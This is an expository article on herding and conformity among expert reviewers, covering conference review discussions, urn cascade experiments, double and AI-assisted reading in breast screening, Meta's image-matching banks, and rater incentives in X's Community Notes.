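The conference accepted 21% of the papers where a positive reviewer opened the discussion, compared with 25% where a negative reviewer did. Herding towards the first speaker would have produced a difference in the opposite direction, but this one could be due to chance (p = 0.12). In a stricter analysis of 937 papers, the rates were 21% and 26% (p = 0.08). Reviewers' average scores changed by 0.01 points in both groups.

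Stelmakh and colleagues report no evidence of herding. The confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from 8 percentage points in favour of negative openers to 1 point in favour of positive ones. Because the requests changed the opener for only about 44% of papers, the benefit of having a positive opener could be perhaps two or three points, but a large benefit is unlikely.

The reviewers did influence each other, however. Their scores for a paper moved closer together during the discussion, and the standard deviation fell by about a fifth in both groups. If three reviewers start at 2, 4 and 6, and each moves halfway towards the average, they end at 3, 4 and 5. The average is still 4, whoever spoke first, but anyone who reads only the final scores will think the reviewers nearly agreed from the start.

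Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hofer and colleagues in which people reviewed the quality of hospital care in pairs. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between different pairs. If discussion had helped reviewers find the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

The trial also leaves some kinds of herding untested. Everyone could read all the reviews before the discussion, so the opener was rarely the first source of a colleague's opinion. The researchers compared only openers with extreme views. They also had to guess from the first scores which papers were borderline, and including any clear cases would have made herding harder to detect. The guess was better than chance, since area chairs classed 30% of these papers as borderline after the discussions, compared with 18%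 of the conference's other papers. Earlier laboratory work cited by Stelmakh and colleagues found that a first speaker who volunteers has more influence than one chosen at random, perhaps because volunteers are more assertive. But the group in that study knew about the random choice, whereas the ICML reviewers didn't.

### Traders and students with the same urns

The last experiment was less realistic, which allowed a precise test of cascades. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran a version of Anderson and Holt's urn game at the Chicago Board of Trade with 55 people from the trading floor, who earned $4 per correct guess. They compared these players with 54 students, who earned $1 per correct guess. Groups of five or six played 15 rounds and learned the right answer after each one.

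Some groups used the original urns. Others used urns in which one colour of ball was weak evidence and the other was much stronger evidence. Players in these groups had to consider how informative the earlier guesses were as well as how many there were.

In theory, a player should sometimes follow the others against her own draw. The traders did so in 49% of these situations and the students in 61%. The difference was not significant in a cautious test that compared whole sessions. Overall, the traders made the theoretically correct choice less often (75% of decisions against 81%), but earned similar amounts relative to the stakes.

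The traders lost little by ignoring the theory, because their early guesses were erratic. In theory, after two guesses of A, a player who draws a ball that points to B should still find A correct 67% of the time. Alevy and colleagues estimate that A was actually correct 51% of the time for the traders and 59% for the students. Traders followed the earlier guesses in about half of such cases, and students did so in 83%.

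With the uneven urns, 12% of traders' cascade decisions led to the wrong answer (8 of 66), significantly less than the students' 25% (25 of 99). Unlike the students, the traders were more willing to follow when the people ahead of them had chosen well in earlier rounds. The rate at which traders joined wrong cascades also fell from 13% in the first three rounds to 2% in the last three, while the students didn't improve.

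The advantage doesn't appear with the original urns, where 10 of the traders' 33 cascade decisions were wrong, compared with 12 of the students' 47. Professional experience also didn't help much when the number of draws pointed to one urn and their strength pointed to the other. Traders made the theoretically correct choice only 42% of the time in those cases, compared with 76% when number and strength agreed. Students had similar trouble. A record that reads only "nine colleagues upheld this" poses a harder version of the same problem because it leaves out the strength of the evidence.

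The experiment can only test whether general habits from traders' work carry over, because traders are not experts on urns. Among the 28 traders who filled in a fuller survey, those who closed all their positions by the end of the day were much more likely to join a cascade than those who held positions overnight. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that experienced professionals can treat others' decisions quite differently from one another.

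### What may reconcile the four experiments

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Own judgment already on record? | Reasons shown with others' verdicts? | How clear was the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin biopsies | Yes, but a year old and out of sight | No | Often ambiguous |
| Grant proposals | Yes, on the same screen | No | Ambiguous |
| Conference papers | Yes, as a written review | Yes | Ambiguous, with disagreement on every paper |
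| Urns | No | No | Draws of known strength |

The experiments also measured different outcomes. The biopsy and grant experiments tested whether a colleague's verdict changes an expert's own at all, and it did. The ICML trial tested whether the colleague who speaks first has more influence than the others because of speaking first. Experts can be influenced by all their colleagues without giving the first speaker extra weight, so the absence of an order effect at ICML doesn't contradict the other results.

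Recording a judgment first probably limits how far experts later change it. Most grant reviewers who changed their score changed it by one point, and the conference reviewers who opened a discussion ended 0.1 to 0.2 points closer to the average. But it doesn't prevent influence, since nearly half of the grant scores changed within minutes of being recorded. A more dependable benefit is that it keeps the first judgment available. The grant organisers could ignore every revision because they had the original scores, whereas a hospital that files only the final diagnosis can't recover what the second pathologist would have thought alone.

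Written reasons may help experts decide whom to follow. A conference reviewer who reads that a proof has a gap can check the proof, but a grant reviewer who sees only scores of "2–5" has to guess why others were unimpressed. This explanation is a conjecture, because no experiment here compared verdicts with and without reasons. The conference trial did not vary the reasons or whether reviewers could see each other's scores.

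Ambiguity matters because uncertain experts have good reason to consider other experts' verdicts. Fewer than half of pathologists agree with each other on biopsies in the middle three classes, according to earlier work that Kerr and colleagues cite, and agreement on grant proposals is only slightly better than chance. When two equally skilled readers disagree, both should be unsure. An analyst who sees a clear malware signature has much less reason to change her verdict because a colleague said "benign", and these experiments provide little evidence about such cases.

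Experienced participants were still influenced by others' verdicts. Everyone in the biopsy trial was a specialist, and the influence didn't depend on years in practice. Experience seems to have affected whom people followed more than whether they followed anyone. The traders paid attention to how well their predecessors had been choosing, which they could do because they saw who guessed what and learned the answer after every round. Ozone's timeline shows a moderator her colleagues' names, but no matter what tool she uses, she can't learn whose verdicts to trust if the team seldom finds out which verdicts were right.

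The biopsy trial most closely matches the situation of a reviewer who opens an escalated case and finds a colleague's verdict. Second readers of mammograms and examiners who verify fingerprint matches are often in that situation too. In the trial, though, the colleague had no AI flag to follow.

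## Breast screening, where second readers can see the first reader's decision

In the skin-biopsy trial, researchers arranged for one expert to see another's verdict, which happens routinely in breast screening. In much of Europe, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for signs of cancer. Each reader either recalls the woman for further tests or passes her until her next routine screen. Some clinics let the second reader see what the first decided, and others hide it.

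If the readers disagree, most programmes send the case to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group makes the final decision. To recall fewer healthy women, some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

Breast screening provides the largest record of reviewers' decisions made with and without knowing a colleague's. Two readers assess every woman's images, the software stores both decisions, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show which were right.

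### Recalls spread more than passes

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between December 2012 and November 2014. The national screening software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second reader by showing only the word "Entered", and it did so for 34% of the women. Their second readers could still have looked up the opinion in the paper notes, but few would have had time.

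For women at their first screen, Cooper and colleagues estimate how often the second reader recalled them:

| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, decision visible | Second reader recalls, decision hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| Pass | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Second readers disagreed with 30.2% of first readers' decisions to recall when they couldn't see them and 25.3% when they could. Seeing the decision therefore reduced disagreement by about a sixth. This is a real influence but far from a cascade, since second readers still disagreed with a quarter of the recalls they could see.

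Seeing a pass made no difference to second readers, and not only because they recalled few of the women the first reader had passed anyway. If a visible pass had also removed one in six of their objections, they would have recalled about 1.95% of these women. The 95% credible interval for readers who saw a pass is 2.15% to 2.50%, so an effect of that size would probably have been noticeable.

Cooper and colleagues had no data on how readers reached their decisions, so any explanation of the difference is conjecture. First readers pass about 95% of women, so a pass is unremarkable, whereas a recall suggests that there is something to find and gives the second reader a reason to keep looking. Readers may also fear missing a cancer more than recalling a woman needlessly, which is how Elmore explained a similar tendency among the pathologists.

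In a programme with arbitration, copying the first reader's recall can do harm even though it looks cautious. Suppose the first reader recalls a healthy woman whom the second reader would have passed. If the second reader objects, an arbitrator reviews the case and may dismiss it, but if the second reader agrees, most centres call the woman back without a third look. First readers recalled 39,407 women in cases where the second reader could see the decision. If visibility caused the whole difference in raw disagreement rates (33.0% when the decision was visible, 38.6% when it was not), second readers would have objected to about 2,200 more of those recalls had they not seen the decision.

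After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader worked blind and 4.16% when the first reader's decision was visible. They found cancer in 0.88% and 0.86% of women, respectively. Per 100,000 women, that is about 195 fewer recalls and 22 more cancers detected with blinding, but the difference in cancers detected could easily be due to chance. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without.

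Cooper and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screens. When these were included, screening caught 82.4% of cancers with blinding and 82.6% without it. Blinding in England therefore appears to reduce false alarms, with no clear gain in cancers caught.

### How much of the difference comes from the centres

First readers chose the blinding setting and second readers could change it, so it was not randomly assigned. Of the 43 centres, 37 used blinding either nearly always or hardly ever, and these two groups may have differed in their patients or in their readers' experience.

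The raw rates are weak evidence that hiding the first reader's decision from second readers reduced recalls. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, 5.09% against 5.35%. That is a relative drop of about 5%, the same as the drop in the final recall rate. First readers may have judged differently because they knew whether a colleague would see their decision, or the centres may have had different habits.

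Cooper and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for the centre, the second reader, the woman's age and whether she had attended before. It still links blinding to fewer recalls. An odds ratio below 1 in this table means that centres were less likely to recall women when the second reader was blinded:

| Women | Odds ratio for recall | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average age (59), screened before | 0.869 | 0.826 to 0.913 |
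| Aged 60, screened before | 0.871 | 0.829 to 0.915 |
| Aged 60, first screen | 0.923 | 0.864 to 0.986 |
| Six centres that used both settings | 0.883 | 0.834 to 0.933 |

The figure of 0.923, which the abstract presents as the overall result, applies only to 60-year-olds at their first screen. Nearly four in five women had attended before, and their odds of recall were about 13% lower with blinding. The result from the six mixed centres is somewhat reassuring because those centres used both settings with broadly the same staff and patients, although readers there still chose when to work blind.

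Differences between centres do not explain the copying well. Second readers at the blinded centres agreed less often with the first reader's decision to recall a woman. A general reluctance to recall would not account for this, because they recalled no fewer of the women whom the first reader had passed. First readers at the blinded centres also recalled fewer women, so their recalls should have been clearer cases and easier to agree with.

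### The Dutch programme, without arbitration

Klompenhouwer and colleagues compared blinded and visible second reading in the south of the Netherlands, where a woman went to hospital for tests if either reader wanted to recall her, with no arbitration. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening catches) was 83.1% with blinding and 75.5% without. Interval cancers were rarer with blinding (1.5 per 1,000 screens against 2.1). The programme also recalled more women with blinding (3.3% against 2.9%), including more healthy women.

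These results are hard to reconcile with the English ones. Under the Dutch rule, a copied recall changes nothing, because the first reader's recall has already sent the woman to hospital. Copying changes the outcome only if the second reader passes a woman he or she would otherwise have recalled. If seeing the first decision lowered sensitivity by influencing the second reader, then Dutch readers were copying passes, which English readers didn't seem to do.

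The rules may explain this. An English reader who recalls a woman after a colleague has cleared her is only asking an arbitrator to look. A Dutch reader may need more confidence to do the same, because doing so overrules the colleague and sends the woman to hospital. No study has tested this explanation, and first readers may also have behaved differently under the two systems.

When the Dutch researchers had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively, their results looked more like the English ones. The recall rate was 2.2% with blinding and 2.3% without, and the positive predictive value was 31.2% against 27.5%. Sensitivity was 76.0% against 72.7%, so the third reader dismissed many of the extra cancers that blinded readers had found. The researchers didn't test the differences between these two arms directly.

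Hiding the first decision doesn't make two readers fully independent. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 screens from the same region after it had adopted blinding (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, 2018). The first reader caught 616 of the 866 known cancers, or 71%. Second readers caught 82 of the remaining 250, or 33%. If they had been equally skilled and their mistakes had been completely independent of the first reader's, they would have caught 71% of those too.

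Some of the others were interval cancers that may not have been visible on the mammogram. But the gap also suggests that readers find the same cancers difficult, like the reviewers in the earlier example who all missed the same disguised outputs. Coolen and colleagues also mention a possible shared influence. Both radiologists could see a note from the person who took the images on whether she would recall the woman, so the note was a shared signal, like an AI flag.

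### Whose decisions second readers follow

de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations at a Scottish centre where second readers started blind but could choose to look at the first reader's opinion and identity. They scored the agreement of 81 pairs of readers on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.58, but individual pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

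Pairs agreed more when the first reader was more experienced than when the second reader was. The difference in experience accounts for about 16% of the variation in agreement across pairs. Skill alone can't easily explain this pattern, because two people who judge independently should agree equally often whichever goes first. De Vries and colleagues could test ten readers, and four of them showed significantly different agreement with the same partners depending on who read first.

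Deferring to a more experienced reader can be sensible, and de Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing the first reader's opinion. But if novices hide their doubts whenever a senior reader has gone first, the senior reader's mistakes get the weakest check.

De Vries and colleagues found no significant link between a pair's agreement and its rates of recall or cancer detection. This is only mildly reassuring, because the pairs' figures were very uncertain. The pair with the fewest cases read 118 mammograms, enough to expect only one cancer. The researchers also had no usable data on interval cancers, where missed cases would appear, and no record of which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

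The work saved by agreement is much easier to measure. A pair of readers with an agreement score of 0.8 sends 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbitrator than a pair with a score of 0.4. A manager would see that reduction immediately, while any cancers missed because of it might take years to appear.

### A panel that knows who raised the alarm

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, added an AI reader to the two radiologists. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report that all three assessed each mammogram without seeing the others' decisions. If any of them flagged it, two radiologists met as a panel to decide whether to recall the woman. The panel could see the AI's score and an outline of anything the AI had marked, and knew whether colleagues had found anything suspicious.

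The trial's headline result was good for the AI. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers among 55,581 women, compared with 250 for two radiologists. But cases still had to get past the panel. In a 2025 analysis of 54,991 women, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, broke down the panel's decisions by who had flagged the case:

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Panel recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
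|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by the AI. But among the women it recalled, those flagged by the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged by one radiologist.

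The counts also show how much each flag raised the recall rate. When one radiologist had flagged a case, a flag from the AI raised the rate by 24 percentage points, and a flag from the second radiologist raised it by 43. The increases were almost the same when two of the three had already flagged the case, at 25 points for adding the AI's flag to both radiologists' and 44 for adding the second radiologist's flag to the AI's and the first radiologist's.

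The cancer rates suggest that the AI's flag deserved more weight than the second radiologist's. When one radiologist alone flagged a case, the hospital found cancer in 0.5% of the women. When the AI agreed, the rate was 9.7%, about 20 times as high. When the second radiologist agreed but the AI did not, it was 1.4%. Part of the twentyfold rise comes from the panel's choices, because the panel recalled more women when the AI agreed and the rates include only diagnosed cancers. But the panel recalled these women less than three times as often, which leaves most of the rise unexplained. The two rates without an AI flag are less certain because each is based on nine cancers.

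### What two colleagues' silence is worth

A panel that reviews a case flagged only by the AI knows that two readers have already looked at the images and found nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think that this "nudged" panels towards dismissing such cases. The readers' decisions not to flag a case can have the same effect on a panel as explicit objections to recall.

Giving these passes weight is partly reasonable. The hospital found cancer in 7.2% of all 3,002 cases that the AI flagged, but in 1.0% of those that both radiologists had passed. The panel's reluctance to recall these women lowered the second figure, but probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

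How much a pass should count depends on whether the radiologist noticed the spot that the AI marked. Suppose the spot has a 20% chance of being cancer, and radiologists who examine such spots recall 80% of the cancers and 10% of the harmless ones. If two radiologists independently examine the spot and both pass it, the chance of cancer falls to about 1%. If neither notices it, their passes are no evidence about it and the chance is still 20%.

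The panel sees the same two passes whether the readers dismissed the spot or never considered it. It can therefore reject a correct AI flag because of readers who never considered the spot, even though an extra reader is most useful in those cases. The AI had marked the correct location of all 19 cancers that only it flagged, so the panel at least knew where to look.

Even if both radiologists did examine the spot, two passes provide less than twice as much evidence as one. Coolen and colleagues' figures suggest that readers often overlook the same cancers, so a panel that treats the passes as independent makes an error called correlation neglect.

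### Other reasons to dismiss the AI's flag

The Swedish data can't separate deference to colleagues from distrust of the AI. Two radiologists had cleared every case that only the AI flagged, whereas one radiologist and the AI had cleared any case that only the other radiologist flagged. The panel might also have included a radiologist who had cleared the case earlier and was defending that decision.

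Another possible explanation is the images themselves. Dembrower and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, say these mammograms may have "image signs that are less obvious for a radiologist". If so, the panel might have dismissed them even without knowing who had passed them.

The contrast between 22% and 3.4% is also weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks, because both figures are averages over the women the panel recalled and don't show what it would have found among those it didn't. Suppose a few AI flags look alarming to anyone who checks and many are plainly harmless. A panel that recalls only the women with alarming flags will have a low recall rate and find cancer in many of the women it recalls, without making a mistake. Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow up interval cancers among the dismissed cases, which would provide a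 better test.

Two later studies let one compare how panels in other countries treated cases that only the AI had flagged. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report GEMINI, a Scottish study in which extra reviewers checked 1,345 cases that the AI wanted to recall and routine double reading didn't. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a panel much like the Swedish one, and subtracting their results for double reading from those for triple reading gives the German figures:

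| Country | Flagged by AI only | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Scotland | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Germany | 861 | 17% | 7% | 1.2 |

The German panel recalled about four times the share of women that the other two did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. One would expect this if most of the cancers a panel can recognise are in the few cases that look worst. The result suggests that the Swedish panel would have gained little by recalling many more women. The comparison is rough, because the three programmes used different AI systems and screened different populations.

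The Scottish reviewers gave ordinary medical reasons for most dismissals. In 54% of the cases they didn't recall, the area hadn't changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram, and in 30% the AI had marked something with benign features. These reasons may be sound, but a reviewer who expects to find nothing can also use them too quickly. Nearly two thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, and reviewers still found three of the 11 cancers in that time.

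Follow-up data can show how often such dismissals are wrong. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), Warren, Venton and colleagues had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate old cases from two London centres. For some cases, the two opinions came from the original first reader and an AI, and the arbitrators knew which opinion was the AI's. The researchers already knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

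The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 wrong recalls and 93 of its correct ones, so about 96% of their overrulings were right. Of the women in those 93 cases, 80 had cancers that the original screening had missed and doctors found only later. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 32% of interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 9% and 6%, so most of the difference disappeared.

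Deference to a colleague's pass may have contributed, but many of the AI's correct recalls were unconvincing. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so its recall was correct but gave the arbitrators no good reason to agree. In another 20, it had marked harmless spots as well as the cancer. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the cases in the AI group that went to arbitration. The AI didn't use those images, so arbitrators may have dismissed spots it had marked because they looked the same as three years before.

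Radiologists are sometimes more willing than this to follow an AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes German software that alerts radiologists when they are about to mark a mammogram as normal but the AI rates it as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about nine cancers per 100 alerts shown, compared with one per 100 flags in Sweden.

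The difference is partly that the German software issued alerts only for the most suspicious images. But the alert also reached a single radiologist who was still deciding, before a panel could weigh it against two colleagues' judgments that the images were normal.

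## Content moderation systems that carry earlier decisions forward

Social media platforms often record a single decision about a post, and their moderation systems reuse it, sometimes on every copy of the post. Breast screening programmes eventually learn which decisions were right, partly through biopsies, but no comparable test can settle whether a post broke the rules.

### How one decision reaches the next case

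Tools such as Ozone show a moderator her colleagues' past decisions in her queue, and she can take them into account or ignore them.

Earlier decisions can also reach a moderator through a classifier. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which models learned from Reddit's history which comments a community would remove. A moderator who reviews a flag from such a model is partly seeing her predecessors' decisions. In two audits that *Venire* cites, moderators who reviewed old comments again disagreed with the original outcome in 26% and 28% of cases. A classifier that learned the log perfectly would reproduce these debatable decisions without marking them as debatable.

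Software can also apply a decision to every matching copy without a moderator looking at the copies. Meta's matching banks do this, and the case of a cartoon about the Colombian police shows in unusual detail how they can fail.

### The Colombian police cartoon

A Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks. These banks store images as strings of data called hashes, and Meta's software scans new or existing posts for matches. Depending on the bank, the software deletes the match, covers it with a warning or leaves it alone.

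According to the Oversight Board's full decision, a human reviewer had mistakenly entered the cartoon into a bank for criminal organisations. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter that kind of bank, so if staff followed the rule, both reviewers made the same mistake. The Board didn't report whether the second reviewer could see the first one's decision. The second may have deferred to the first, or both may have misread the cartoon independently.

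Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers ruled in their favour 210 times (98%). The successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties it had imposed on users. It barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

The reviewers who decided the appeals were nearly always right, but their verdicts only restored individual posts. The bank entry stayed in place, and the software could keep removing the same image. A few of these verdicts should have been enough to prompt a review of the entry. Suppose 1% of banked images are there by mistake, and independent reviewers grant 98% of appeals over those images but only 10% of appeals over the rest. After two successful appeals and no failed ones, the entry is about as likely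 as not to be a mistake. A third successful appeal raises the odds to more than nine to one in favor of a mistake.

The user's appeal in the Board's case was one of the few that failed. Meta dropped its original reason for removing the cartoon but decided that the cartoon broke its rules on violence and incitement. The earlier removal could have anchored the reviewer, but a reviewer could also have applied the violence policy to a cartoon of a beating without that influence. The Board didn't describe what the reviewer saw.

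The bank removed the copies without a reviewer's involvement, and nearly everyone who later judged an appeal disagreed with the removal. In a cascade, most of them would have followed the earlier decision. Hiding earlier decisions from reviewers might prevent a cascade, but it would have done little here. Meta needed a way to update the bank when appeals succeeded.

A bank can also provide reviewers with guidance on the content it matches instead of triggering automatic action, and Meta told the Board that some banks do this. A reviewer who is told that an image matches a prohibited one is seeing a record of a peer's decision and may well follow it.

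### What Meta agreed to change

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images after many successful appeals, set time limits for removing mistaken entries, and publish error rates for each content policy. Meta published its replies in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

Meta agreed in part to the reassessments. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matching posts for another review after a few successful appeals. It was also testing a "hygiene sweep" to find patterns in the causes of false matches. Some teams already removed heavily appealed content from the banks within 48 hours, but Meta declined to set one deadline for all banks. It refused to publish the error rates in the form the Board wanted, arguing that figures for individual banks would give an incomplete picture. Outsiders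 therefore can't tell how common such mistakes are.

Staff can move a wrongly banked image into an "ignore" bank, which protects its copies from removal. The ignore bank also applies one decision automatically, so if a reviewer wrongly clears an image, its copies may stay up, with no removals for anyone to appeal.

Automatic matching is useful when the original decision is right. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) summarises a later Board case about an AI-generated image of an Indian woman. A user reported the image as pornography, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review. After the Board selected the case, Meta removed the image and added it to a bank for automatic matching, so people don't have to report every copy and rely on each report being reviewed.

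Meta handles copies more cautiously in its own programme of user-written notes. When its systems find posts identical or nearly identical to one with a note, it asks contributors whether the note should appear on those too, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. This takes more human effort, but it gives people a chance to object before a mistake spreads.

### Community Notes and the reward for agreement

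On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers in the Community Notes programme write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. People judge every note, but they have a reason to agree with each other. X displays a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

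To measure this, an algorithm fits a simple formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The viewpoint numbers are positive for one camp and negative for the other, and they correspond closely to the political left and right. For a rater with a viewpoint of 0.5, the predicted rating is 0.6 higher for a note with a viewpoint of 0.6 than for an equally helpful note with a viewpoint of −0.6. The algorithm attributes this difference to viewpoint and displays a note only if its helpfulness term is at least 0.4, so enthusiasm from one camp is not enough.

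In September 2022, Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact. A contributor gains points when her rating matches a note's eventual status and loses points when it doesn't. Twitter announced that new contributors would start at zero and need five points before they could write notes.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings from before and after 1 October 2022 and found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between the formula's viewpoint term and their ratings fell from 0.792 to 0.525, where 1 would mean that ordering notes by this term exactly reproduced the order of the ratings.

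The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters. Raters who want to match the outcome have good reason to avoid such notes, because the outcome is harder to guess when people disagree.

Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these changes with a model in which a rater compromises between her private judgment and the outcome she expects:

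reported rating = *ρ* × private judgment + (1 − *ρ*) × expected outcome

Suppose a rater would give a note 0.1 but expects it to end up at 0.9. If *ρ* is 0.9, she reports 0.18, which is closest to "not helpful". If *ρ* is 0.4, she reports 0.58, which is closest to "somewhat helpful". The model assumes that *ρ* is lower for more controversial notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, under this kind of conformity, the algorithm no longer recovers the true helpfulness of every note, however many people rate it. It also misclassifies some moderate members of the minority as members of the majority.

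### What raters know about other people's ratings

A rater can conform to an outcome only if she has some idea of what it will be, and X's rules for Community Notes seem designed to make that hard. A new note is visible only to contributors while it waits for ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). X waits 48 hours before publishing the rating data. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes a score that counts a rating only if the rater made it within those 48 hours and generally before the note received a verdict, so she can't earn credit by waiting for the result and copying it.

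Raters still get some clues about how others have rated a note. Community Notes chooses which notes to show raters partly by how well the notes have been rated so far, so seeing a note in the list is a weak sign that early raters liked it. Raters may also have read other notes on the same post. But they mostly have to guess from experience what kind of note succeeds.

She sees no run of decisions to follow, so this isn't a cascade in the strict sense. Her position is closer to that of the moderator whose quality score depends on a second person's agreement.

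The related score is the share of a contributor's counted ratings that matched the final verdict, leaving aside a penalty for endorsing abusive notes. Her ratings enter the second round of scoring only if this score is at least 0.66. If she matches the verdict on 60 of 100 notes, her ratings are therefore excluded from that round, whether her 40 dissents were careless or well founded.

Once X displays a note, everyone can see that raters found it helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, compared the ratings of 43,782 displayed notes in the four hours before and after display. The number of ratings rose by 39%. The surplus of positive over negative ratings grew among people whose past ratings resembled the note writer's and among those with no clear leaning, while ratings from people with opposing views became more negative. About 30%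 of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status.

If the visible verdict persuaded people, the opponents should have become more favourable too. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the verdict, because displaying the note also exposes it to a much larger audience. Chuai and colleagues measured positive ratings minus negative ones, so more ratings can also widen the gap between the camps even if no one changes their mind. If the credit rules worked as documented, most of these late raters also had nothing to gain by matching the verdict.

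### Other explanations for the shift

The fall in the minority's share is weak evidence of conformity by itself. If nobody had changed sides but the pool of raters had grown by 15%, with every newcomer on the majority side, the share would have fallen by the same amount. Twitter did start admitting larger groups of contributors when it introduced Rating Impact. It also began showing notes to more US users, and around the same time it relaxed its definition of a helpful note. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the US held midterm elections in November.

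Because the group of 1,202 users was fixed, newcomers can't have directly caused the fall in correlation. Alimohammadi and colleagues also found that users who joined before October moved further towards the majority than those who joined later. Both results support a change in behaviour, but they don't show that the new score caused it. Twitter announced the five-point threshold for new contributors, so it isn't clear how much earlier contributors had to lose. The group also included raters from both sides, so the correlation doesn't show who changed.

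The notes may also have changed. On average, their viewpoint numbers moved closer to zero after the rollout. If people were writing less partisan notes, viewpoint would predict ratings less well even if every rater judged as before.

A more favourable reading is that the score worked. Twitter wanted people to reward notes that both camps would find useful, and if a rater learns to care more about sources and less about politics, her ratings will also be less closely tied to her viewpoint. In that case her private judgment would have improved, whereas conformity would only hide what she thought. The ratings alone don't show which happened, because nobody recorded what raters thought before they considered the likely outcome.

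Alimohammadi and colleagues also report that the algorithm's average squared error in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76%. One might expect ratings to become easier to predict if raters had simply become less partisan, or if they all conformed to an outcome that everyone could foresee. The rise therefore fits conformity only if raters made very different guesses about the outcome. It could also come from the other changes that autumn.

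Conformity is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. There was an incentive to agree, and the changes went in the direction one would expect from it. The experiments with experts make this explanation more believable, since faculty members revised their scores for grant proposals even though they gained nothing by agreeing.

### Scoring raters by consistency

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't penalise a rater for being in the minority. It starts by fitting the usual formula, which already allows for her leniency and viewpoint. It then measures how far her actual ratings fall from the predicted ones. Raters who stay close to their predictions get more weight when the algorithm fits the formula again. The weight is

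1 / (average squared difference between a rater's actual and predicted ratings)

Suppose one rater often disagrees with the majority, but the formula predicts her ratings to within about 0.1. Her weight is 1 / 0.1², or 100. Another rater usually agrees with the majority but is erratic, so the formula's predictions of his ratings are typically off by 0.4. His weight is 1 / 0.4², or about 6. Her ratings count 16 times as much as his, even though she agrees with the majority less often.

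In a test on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the new rule predicted the following week's ratings better than the standard algorithm did. Its median error was 28% smaller and its mean error 6% smaller, so it seems to have improved typical predictions much more than the worst ones.

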